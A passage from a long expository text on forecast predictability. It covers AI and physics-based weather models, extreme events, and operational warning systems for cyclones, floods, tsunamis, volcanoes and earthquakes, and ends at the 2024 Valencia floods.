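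Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-graining, the removal of small or fast detail from the training data, explains all three observations. A network trained only on the slow variables has to learn the average drag of the fast ones, because its data contain no other trace of them, so it acts as its own parameterisation. But it has no fast variables in which a small error could multiply, and errors grew about eight times more slowly in it than in the true system.

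Leaving out the fast variables improves the forecast because a trained network is always slightly wrong, and when it simulates the fast variables too, they amplify its errors. Omitting them loses some information but removes a larger source of error. The toy atmosphere itself is no more predictable, since its fast variables still disturb the slow ones. With exact equations and an exact starting state, simulating everything would still give the best forecast.

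Hassanzadeh and colleagues then checked whether a full-sized weather model behaves the same way. Huawei released four versions of Pangu-Weather, which move the forecast forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. People normally combine them to take as few steps as possible, but the researchers ran each on its own. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, beginning at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

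Part of that drop probably comes simply from taking more steps, since each step adds an error. The 24-hour version reaches day nine in nine steps, while the 1-hour version takes 48 steps just to reach day two. The 1-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call a warning sign, and its errors didn't always grow fastest where it rained, as they do in physics-based models. In the toy atmosphere, where the evidence is cleaner, networks that got only the slow variables kept most of their coarse behaviour even at the shortest step, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

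Blurring does not seem to explain why AI weather models lack butterfly-like growth of small errors. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is smoother than any one of them and might hide that growth. But all the networks for the toy atmosphere were trained this way, and those with complete data still showed butterfly-like growth. GenCast also lacks this growth, even though it blurs very little.

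Research on turbulence independently supports this. In *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026) used a shell model like the one in which Bandak and colleagues studied thermal noise. In the full model, a single microscopic disturbance again spread quickly to the largest swirls. The team then cut off the small swirls and used a neural network to supply their effect. This suppressed the butterfly effect, so disturbances to the starting state took much longer to spread. When the researchers added random kicks at the cutoff, the uncertainty grew nearly as fast as in the full model.

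### What this means for fine simulation

These results suggest that a forecaster can predict the large pattern without simulating the fine detail. The large pattern depends on the combined effect of small motions, and a network can estimate that effect from examples. Even some small, violent features leave traces in the coarse state. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. Its inputs were orders of magnitude coarser than those of the regional models that forecasters use to predict cyclone strength.

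The coarse-graining account does not imply that the limit is further away. The storms and gusts missing from the network still occur in the real atmosphere, where they make the weather diverge from any forecast. A network without the butterfly effect can lose less accuracy to its own imperfections than a physics-based model does, which brings it closer to the limit. Showing that it could go beyond the limit would take skilful forecasts of real weather well past two weeks.

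### Thirty days with the answer in hand

Vonich and Hakim say that they have shown such forecasts to be possible. They left GraphCast's parameters alone and changed its starting states. For each start, they ran a forecast, measured its error L against what ERA5 shows for the following days, and calculated how L would respond to a small change in each number of the starting state. They then moved the start downhill:

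x_new = x_old − η ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the move. They began with the first two days of the forecast, repeated the correction up to 100 times, and then lengthened the period by three days at a time. One start took about four hours on a graphics chip.

They did this for 732 starts, two for every day of 2020. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, which makes the typical error 63 per cent smaller. The worst case improved by 77 per cent. For 61 of the starts, they continued to day 32 with more precise arithmetic. The anomaly correlation for the pressure pattern stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33. Twelve trials with a different reanalysis, NASA's MERRA-2, gave similar improvements, so the result is not specific to ERA5.

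None of these forecasts could have been made in advance, because the method uses the weather of the following two to four weeks to choose the starting state. The harbour manager in Ireland could have had an excellent three-week forecast for any date in 2020 only after those three weeks were over. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that some starting states lead to skilful month-long forecasts, whether or not anyone can find them in time.

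They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting conditions should produce a forecast that stays accurate for a month. Since such starting conditions exist for the real weather and not just for a simulation of it, they conclude that the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

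A simple example shows the gap in this argument. A rule starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step it doubles the number, drops the whole-number part, and records heads if the result is at least one half and tails otherwise. With the right starting number, 30 steps of this rule will exactly reproduce any record of 30 tosses of a real coin. This doesn't make the coin predictable, because the rule is so sensitive to its starting number that someone who already knows the outcome can write it into that number's later digits.

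GraphCast is much less flexible than this rule. Vonich and Hakim's corrections to the initial conditions were only about as large as the typical errors in them, and the initial conditions contain 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32-day sequence they have to reproduce. But weather at neighbouring places and times is so strongly correlated that the sequence contains far fewer independent pieces of information than numbers. GraphCast also doubles small differences every day, so fitting the initial conditions can greatly change the forecast for later weeks.

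*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used the same kind of gradient search to produce storms that never happened. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to the starting state, the model turned it west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Four other hurricanes could be redirected in a similar way. Since slightly different starts can lead to either the real outcome or a fictional one, finding a start that leads to the real one is weak evidence that the outcome was settled in advance. Fitting GraphCast to a month of invented but realistic weather would test this directly. If the fit were as good as for 2020, the month-long hindcasts would be no evidence about how far ahead weather can be predicted.

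Vonich and Hakim also tested the 732 corrected starting states in Pangu-Weather, because corrections that simply removed errors from ERA5 should help any good model. After four days, the corrections cut the mean squared error by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it uses only one of GraphCast's two starting states and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, much of the improvement in GraphCast seems to come from corrections that compensate for its own faults.

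They also considered whether their corrections had merely exploited a flaw in the network. In image recognition, a change too slight for people to notice can make a network misclassify an object. They think this unlikely here, partly because they were reducing the error instead of increasing it. That reason is weak, since an attacker can also work by reducing an error, measured against a chosen wrong answer. A better reason is that the average correction makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence indicates that this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

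That average correction is the part a forecaster could use today, because it requires no knowledge of the coming weeks. Adding it to ordinary starting conditions reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the 86 per cent reduction came from adjustments specific to each date.

Finding those adjustments in time would be very hard even if the real atmosphere behaved like GraphCast. Networks of this kind are normally useful for about nine days. If errors double daily, extending that to 27.5 days adds about 18 doublings, so the starting error would have to be about 260,000 times smaller. The experiment still shows that a coarse network can follow the real large-scale weather for a month from suitable starting conditions, so a 1° grid does not by itself make a forecast diverge from the real weather within two weeks.

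### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model that learns from examples may fail on weather unlike any in its training data. Physics-based models are less prone to this because their equations apply to record-breaking storms as well as ordinary ones. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

In 2025, a team that included several members of Sun and colleagues' group tested this directly. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on data with all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes, removed. That version could not forecast category 5 storms. But when they removed the strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could forecast category 5 storms in both oceans. It could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean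 to the other, which the researchers call translocation, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

Sun and colleagues studied a real case, the floods that hit Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over a box 100 km wide, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third network, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less rain than that maximum. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

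The storm was new to Dubai, but similar low-pressure systems had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the northern hemisphere. The researchers tested whether GraphCast had relied on these examples by editing the training data so that no such storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, then training the network further. GraphCast still predicted the right winds and pressure, but now forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai.

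This shows that rain elsewhere influences the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the network can't extrapolate, because the network learned from the edited data, falsely, that storms of this kind stop at 30 mm. The cyclone experiment is more convincing because it removed the strong storms altogether.

AI weather models can underestimate rare events even when their training data include stronger ones. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain, GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead, although its training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the scarcity of such examples and partly to spectral bias, neural networks' tendency to learn broad patterns better than fine ones. Heavy rain falls in small areas, so a network that smooths the map also lowers the peaks. FuXi's forecast for Dubai illustrates this smoothing.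 It peaked at about 25 mm five days ahead and at 44 mm one day ahead, well above the local record, so the event's rarity can't have been the main obstacle.

AI models can do poorly on storms that move in unusual ways, as well as on unusually strong ones. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse than those models for the few that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

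### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms can mislead, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its ERA5 record for the month. There were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. On the records, HRES beat GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

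In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair because the three networks predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one of them. Suppose the best available evidence points to 38 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The record is broken in about 16 per cent of such cases, and the temperature then averages 41 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 3 °C too low on those days, and almost 5 °C too low on days above 42 °C. The shortfall grows with the margin above the record even though the forecaster has made no mistake, so the same pattern in the networks' forecasts doesn't prove that they are capped.

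Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison for cases in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, so that the outcome played no part in the selection, and HRES still did better. But its lead on heat and cold records depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reran the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead. The networks had smaller errors on these records when the team checked all the forecasts against ERA5, on which the networks had trained, while HRES had smaller errors when the team used ECMWF's own initial conditions. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with both sets of data.

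Comparing ensembles is a fairer test, because a good ensemble can give a record a realistic probability even if its average forecast is below the record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because most weather services correct their forecasts before issuing them.

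| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles did best, and weather station measurements confirmed this. But the simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses. Those misses came largely from members that were too similar to one another and too cool, problems that forecasters can fix without a neural network.

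The AI models also did better in other tests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to HRES and to the three networks that Zhang and colleagues had tested. After recalibration, the networks' forecasts, especially those of GraphCast and FuXi, contained more information about extremes than HRES's did in most settings, including records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two operational AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

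The advantage becomes less certain for the most extreme events. Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps based on the standard deviation of each place's monthly extreme from year to year. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, four AI ensembles scored 55 to 62 per cent better than ECMWF's two days ahead. However, only 28 such cases occurred, and many may belong to the same heatwaves. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18 per cent worse than ECMWF's ensemble. Its better overall score came from fewer false alarms, because ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often when judged against ERA5. Results for wind, which matters most to a harbour, were mixed. Ten days ahead and far beyond the record, only one of the four AI ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's on both scores.

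These replies refute the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. Records of past weather contain no examples of a storm stronger than any yet observed. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, since physics-based climate models can produce large numbers of them. Forecasters would then run the detailed simulations in advance to create training examples, and use the network for daily forecasts.

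## The record of forecasts and warnings in use

Weather centres now run AI models every day alongside their physics-based ones and publish scores for both. These daily forecasts are a harder test than experiments on past weather, because nobody knows the outcome when the centres issue them. For disasters, the record covers timing as well as accuracy, because a warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. That can mean a week for a flood on a large river or a few seconds for an earthquake.

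### Everyday weather

Forecasts improved by roughly a day per decade for about four decades, as Peter Bauer and two co-authors described in 2015. A six-day forecast that year was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts can improve by about six more days before they reach the limit, so progress could continue for some sixty years at the old pace.

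AI models have sped up the improvement in weather forecasts. ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into routine use in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of the physics-based system, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. For rain, the improvement is about 10 per cent, equivalent to an extra half a day to a day of lead time. At the earlier rate of improvement, that gain would have taken five to ten years.

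The physics-based system is improving too. An upgrade in November 2024 raised its ensemble scores for the upper air by more than any other upgrade since 2011. It also cut the number of large errors in temperature and wind near the ground by about a tenth in the northern mid-latitudes.

A finer grid still helps in some places. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* notes that AIFS runs on a coarser grid than the physics-based model. Its advantage in forecasting wind is larger over flat country than over complex terrain. The physics-based model also scores better with a 4.4 km grid than with a 9 km grid.

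The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, introduced its AI models in December 2025. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site, one of them produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 per cent of the computing that the conventional model needs. In early results, NOAA's AI ensemble stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based one. The agency also combines the two ensembles, using 31 members from each, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combination consistently beats both.

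A short calculation shows why mixing helps. If two forecasts have the same typical error e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

e √((1 + ρ)/2)

AI and physics-based models make partly different mistakes, so each adds information that the other lacks. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the average of the two forecasts is about 11 per cent more accurate than either alone.

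Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes the company's newest global model, which produces a forecast every hour from live satellite images and maps near-ground temperature on a 5 km grid. Google scores its rain forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible amount of rain. The score improved by up to 60 per cent against NASA's satellite estimates of rainfall, but by only 10 per cent against rain gauges at short lead times. Google trained the model on the satellite estimates, so the gauges are probably the better guide to what people on the ground will notice.

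Other work tries to get more information out of the observations. In November 2026 ECMWF began running in real time a neural network that forecasts directly from observations, without data assimilation (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). If this approach matures, it will address errors in the initial conditions, the largest remaining source of forecast error.

Forecasts have a limited record of success beyond two weeks. ECMWF's technical advisory committee saw some improvement in the second week, but no statistically robust gain in forecasting unusually warm summer weeks or cold winter weeks three to four weeks ahead. The centre's first AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, announced on 4 December, are experimental (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*), so they have no track record yet. Seasonal forecasts do better when the tropical Pacific is far from normal. NOAA predicted the very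 strong El Niño of 2026 months in advance, according to its *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). ECMWF's seasonal forecast missed the cold over North America in the winter of 2024–25, when the Pacific signal was weaker.

### Tropical cyclones

After each season, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares all its forecasts with what the storms did. Its baseline is a statistical forecast that knows the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but nothing about the present atmosphere. If e_b is the baseline's error and e_f the forecast's, then

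skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b

Official three-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 misplaced storms by 158 km on average, compared with 544 km for the baseline. Their skill, the percentage by which they reduced the baseline's error, was 71 per cent. The table gives average errors for that season from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which compared all the models on the same forecasts. The wind error is the error in the storm's maximum wind.

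| Forecast | Position error after 1, 3 and 5 days (km) | Wind error after 1, 3 and 5 days (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 58, 151, 312 | 17, 27, 38 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 49, 123, 321 | 17, 27, 41 |
| ECMWF (physics-based, global) | 70, 190, 323 | 27, 55, 65 |
| NOAA's GFS (physics-based, global) | 85, 238, 671 | 24, 48, 60 |
| NOAA's HAFS-A (physics-based, regional) | 84, 198, 334 | 20, 30, 40 |
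| Statistical baseline | 164, 544, 794 | 25, 57, 69 |

Google DeepMind's model had the smallest position errors up to three days ahead and matched the best forecasts of wind. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts, so small differences at that range mean little. In the eastern Pacific, where storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, the model's five-day error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecasts. NHC's forecasters had begun to use the model's output during the season, so the official forecasts aren't independent of it.

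In 2026 the gap in position forecasts widened. Up to 6 September, the AI model's five-day position errors over the Atlantic and Pacific together were as much as 30 per cent below NHC's, while its wind errors were about the same, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the season, Isaias, came in October.

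The storm Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Three days earlier, Google DeepMind's model had forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours and had come closest to the location. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA had put the storm too far west and at least 24 hours too late, according to an analysis by the company HurriLab reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). If a forecast puts landfall a day too late, people may still be on the road when the wind arrives.

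Emergency managers need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate on average. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the AI model had the smallest position errors, but its track shifted back and forth from one run to the next, while NHC moved its forecast track gradually east. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because officials can't order, cancel and reorder an evacuation within a few hours.

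A team at the University at Albany has tested the Google model on a larger sample of 385 cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. The model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, its ensemble spread was too narrow, and its accuracy varied between oceans. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) equates the model's gain of a day or more in lead time with about a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

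For decades, a storm's intensity has been harder to forecast than its track. Since the early 2000s, NHC's position errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent, while its wind speed errors have fallen only modestly. Large-scale winds steer a storm, but its strength depends on conditions within a few dozen kilometres of the eye. Forecasts are worst during rapid intensification, when the maximum wind rises by at least 56 km/h within a day. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 such episodes, which were the main reason NHC's average wind error two days ahead was 25 km/h, against a target of 19 km/h.

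An AI model needs suitable training data to forecast intensity. ECMWF's AI model beat NHC's position forecasts in 2025 but had practically no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google's model was trained on data that included records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models, because reanalyses smooth out a cyclone's violent core. In August 2026 ECMWF added a correction to its single AI forecast that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it had not yet extended this to the AI ensemble.

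More measurements also help. NHC's position forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra data from aircraft that fly into and around the storms. Forecasters issue a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds are expected and a warning about 36 hours before. People can start planning earlier, but they have to allow for wide margins of error. For 2026, NHC set the radius of its five-day forecast circle for the Atlantic at 370 km, large enough to have contained two-thirds of recent storm centres.

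### Tornadoes and flash floods

Tornado warnings come minutes ahead. In recent years the US National Weather Service has warned of roughly 60 per cent of tornadoes before they touched down, on average about ten minutes ahead. Roughly 70 per cent of its tornado warnings have been false alarms. If each correct warning covers one tornado, forecasters issue 200 warnings for every 100 tornadoes. Of those warnings, 60 are right and 140 are false, and 40 tornadoes arrive without one. The critical success index, which divides the hits by the hits, misses and false alarms together, is then

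60/(60 + 40 + 140) = 0.25

Forecasters can catch more tornadoes by warning more readily, but only with more false alarms. Harold Brooks and James Correia found in 2018 that the Weather Service had become more cautious about issuing warnings in about 2012, so false alarms fell slightly and it missed more tornadoes.

Tornado warnings are limited partly by the physics of storms and partly by what radar can measure. Only about a quarter of the rotating thunderstorms that radar detects produce a tornado, and the air motions that determine whether one forms happen within minutes in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Radar beams often pass above that layer. A beam tilted half a degree upwards is about 1.5 km above the ground at a distance of 100 km, because it climbs and the Earth curves away beneath it.

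To warn earlier, forecasters would have to rely on a simulation before the rotation appears on radar. NOAA's experimental Warn-on-Forecast System runs an ensemble of such simulations on a 3 km grid, taking in new radar data every 15 minutes and forecasting up to six hours ahead. In May 2024 it helped forecasters give more than an hour's notice of the danger around Greenfield, Iowa, where a violent tornado struck. Such notice covers an area rather than a particular street, so people in the tornado's path still need the short-range warning to know when to take shelter.

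Forecasters can give somewhat more warning of flash floods, but they struggle to predict which valley will flood. On the afternoon of 3 July 2025, the Weather Service issued a flood watch for part of central Texas, saying that up to 7 inches (180 mm) of rain could fall in isolated areas. At 1:14 the next morning it issued a flash flood warning that included Kerr County, and at 4:03 it declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent message. Officials said the Guadalupe River had risen about 8 metres in 45 minutes. More than 130 people died across the region, including 27 children and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the river.

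The warning came about three hours before the worst of the flood, but it came in the middle of the night, phone reception along the river was patchy, and the county had no sirens there. The earlier watch had given people half a day's notice, but it covered a wide region where most places would see no disaster. The river drains about 750 square kilometres above the village of Hunt, the area of a square 27 km across. In Durran and Weyn's thunderstorm simulations, forecasts lost all skill at scales below 25 km within four hours. Predicting at bedtime which valley of this size will flood overnight is therefore close to the limit of what is possible, unless mountains or some other fixed feature keeps the rain over one place.

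### River floods

Large rivers are much easier to forecast, because the rain has already fallen when the forecaster begins. A flood crest that moves downstream at 1.5 metres per second covers 130 km a day, so a town 650 km below the heavy rain has five days' notice if someone measures the river upstream. Most of the world's rivers have no gauge, though, so forecasters have to estimate the flow from rain, soil and terrain.

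In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google tested a neural network for forecasting floods on rivers without gauges. It uses weather data, weather forecasts and fixed facts about each river basin, and it retains information about past conditions, such as how wet the soil has become. The researchers trained it on records from 5,680 gauges and simulated ungauged rivers by testing it on rivers whose gauges they had left out of the training.

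They scored hits and false alarms together. If P is the share of predicted floods that happened and R is the share of actual floods that the model predicted, the score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On ungauged rivers, the network's forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the leading physics-based global system. The network also predicted floods of a size expected once every five years about as well as GloFAS predicted yearly floods.

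The gain was largest where local forecasts had been weakest, as in much of Africa. Flow forecasts still depend on rain forecasts, which set the lead time on short, steep rivers. Flow forecasts also give little information about which streets will flood, because that depends on levees, blocked culverts and differences of a few centimetres in ground height.

### Tsunamis

A tsunami travels at a speed of √(gh), where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the water depth. In an ocean 4 km deep, that is about 200 metres per second, or 710 km/h. A wave from Japan therefore takes ten hours or more to reach California, and sensors on the ocean floor can measure it on the way. On the coast nearest the earthquake, the first waves can arrive within half an hour.

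The hard part for those coasts is finding out quickly how the seafloor moved. Three minutes after Japan's earthquake of 11 March 2011 began, the country's meteorological agency estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 3 to 6 metres for the worst-hit coasts. The true magnitude was about 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The agency did not raise its forecast to 10 metres or more for some coasts until 28 minutes after the earthquake began, and many people did not receive the new forecast because of power cuts. More than 18,000 people died or went missing.

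In 2025 Stefan Henneking and colleagues showed how to forecast a tsunami from the motion of the seafloor. They built a digital twin of the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the coast between northern California and Vancouver Island. A digital twin is a simulation that is kept up to date with live measurements of the real system. When the seafloor jolts upwards, it starts a tsunami and sends sound waves through the water. The sound reaches pressure sensors on the seafloor long before the tsunami reaches land. The digital twin uses the pressure readings to calculate how the seafloor moved and then how high the waves will be.

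Calculating this directly would take far too long in an emergency. The calculation has to find the motion of every patch of seafloor in every second, which is about a billion numbers. Henneking's team estimated that finding the best values by the usual methods would take 50 years on a machine with 512 graphics chips.

The thermometer example from data assimilation shows the way out. The best estimate there, 12.4 °C, combined a forecast of 10 °C with a reading of 13 °C, and one can also write it as

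10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10)

The weight of 0.8 is 2²/(2² + 1²), so it depends only on the typical errors of the forecast (2 °C) and the thermometer (1 °C). A forecaster can calculate the weight the day before and needs only one multiplication when the reading arrives.

For the tsunami, let m be the seafloor motion, d the pressure readings and F the matrix that gives the readings any motion would produce:

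d = Fm + noise

If the likely motions and the noise both follow bell-shaped distributions around zero, with covariances Γ and Σ, the best estimate of the motion is

m̂ = ΓFᵀ(FΓFᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ d

Everything in front of d plays the part of the 0.8. If a second matrix G turns seafloor motion into wave heights near the coast, the forecast is Gm̂, and the whole chain collapses into a single matrix Q that multiplies the readings:

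q = Qd

None of this depends on the particular earthquake, so the team could calculate Q in advance.

Even the advance work needed a shortcut, because 600 sensors reporting once a second for 420 seconds give d 252,000 entries, and a straightforward calculation of F would take one large wave simulation for each. The ocean's depth and the speed of sound in it hardly change during an earthquake, so a push on the seafloor at second 100 has the same effect as one at second 0, only 100 seconds later. The team therefore needed only one simulation per sensor, or 600 in all. They ran this part on El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, using up to 43,520 of its chips. Once Q and the related matrices were stored, a small group of graphics chips turned the readings into a forecast with error bars in 0.2 seconds, roughly ten billion times faster than the direct method.

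The calculation is exact for the equations the team used, but the test used a simulated earthquake and simulated sensors. No network of 600 seafloor sensors exists off Cascadia, though Japan has cabled networks of 150 or more stations along its Pacific coast. The equations also assume that the waves are small compared with the water's depth. This assumption fails where the water runs up onto land, so flood maps need a further model. The readings take minutes to collect, so warnings are now limited by the sensors and the time people need to reach high ground, rather than by computation.

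The method works because the ocean's response to a push is proportional to the push and the same every time. Weather forecasters can't copy it because the atmosphere's response depends on the weather at that moment, so a matrix calculated in advance would be out of date before anyone could use it.

Tsunami forecasts for distant coasts are more reliable, but they err on the side of caution. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, Japan advised more than 1.9 million people to evacuate. It forecast waves of up to 3 metres, but the highest wave its tide gauges recorded was about 1.3 metres.

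### Volcanoes

Rising magma cracks rock, swells the ground and releases gas, so volcanoes often give signs before they erupt. Timely alerts based on these signs are less common. Charlotte Winson and colleagues (2014) compared official alert levels with what followed for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. The alert level properly reflected the danger before the eruption began in only 19 per cent of cases, and in about 30 per cent of larger eruptions.

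Alerts were better at volcanoes whose vents had been closed, probably because magma has to force its way through, which produces longer and stronger signals. Seismologists recorded two months of rising unrest before Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people in time. Steam explosions give less warning. When Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in September 2014, its alert was at the lowest level and hikers were around the summit, and 63 people died or went missing.

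A false alarm can be very expensive. In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated some 70,000 people from around La Soufrière for months, but the volcano produced only steam explosions. Winson and colleagues found that observatories had become more willing over the years to raise the alert without being sure of an eruption. Counting every such alert as justified raises the share of appropriate alerts from 19 to 55 per cent.

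Repeated eruptions at one place make forecasting easier. On Iceland's Reykjanes peninsula, magma has repeatedly refilled the same shallow reservoir since late 2023. When ground sensors show that the reservoir is nearly as full as it was before the last eruption, the authorities prepare for another within days or weeks. The last warning is a burst of small earthquakes as the magma breaks out, sometimes less than an hour before lava reaches the surface. At most volcanoes, scientists have no such series of eruptions to learn from, and the magma's pressure and the strength of the rock above it are as hard to measure as the stress on a fault.

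### Earthquakes already under way

Earthquake early warning does not predict anything in the seismologist's sense. It detects an earthquake that has begun and sends a message that outruns the shaking. The first waves, which do little damage, travel through the crust at about 6 km per second, and the stronger ones that follow at about 3.5. If a system needs 8 seconds from the start of the quake to send its alert, a person r kilometres away gets a warning of

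r/3.5 − 8 seconds

The alert gives 21 seconds of warning at 100 km from the earthquake and 6 seconds at 50 km. Within 28 km, where the shaking is usually worst, it comes too late. Faster computers would shorten the delay only slightly, because most of it is the time the waves take to reach enough sensors.

Countries such as Japan and Mexico use dense networks of seismometers to warn people of earthquakes, while Google uses phones. A phone that is lying still can detect the first waves with the motion sensor that it uses to rotate its screen. When many phones in one area report shaking at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and size. In 2025, Richard Allen and colleagues reported on the system's first three years. It detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts in 98 countries. Of the 1,279 events that had triggered alerts by March 2024, three were false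 alarms. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and a mass message that made many phones vibrate caused the other.

Among users who gave feedback, 85 per cent had felt shaking. The alert reached 36 per cent before the shaking, 28 per cent during it and 23 per cent after it. The phones and the national systems together raised the number of people with access to early warning from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion.

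The system's worst failure came when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye early on 6 February 2023. Its first estimates were below magnitude 5. Google told the BBC in 2025 that the system had sent its loudest alert, which overrides a silenced phone, to only 469 people. An improved program, rerun on the same data, would have sent that alert to 10 million. Better software can therefore help a good deal, but a large earthquake also takes time to grow. This one ruptured more than 300 km of fault over more than a minute, and in the first seconds the signals from a large earthquake look much like those from a moderate one.

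### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had warned for days of extreme rain in the province of Valencia when it raised its warning to red, the highest level, at about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024. The forecast was good. The rain gauge at Turís, west of the city of Valencia, later recorded 772 mm in a day, including 185 mm in one hour.

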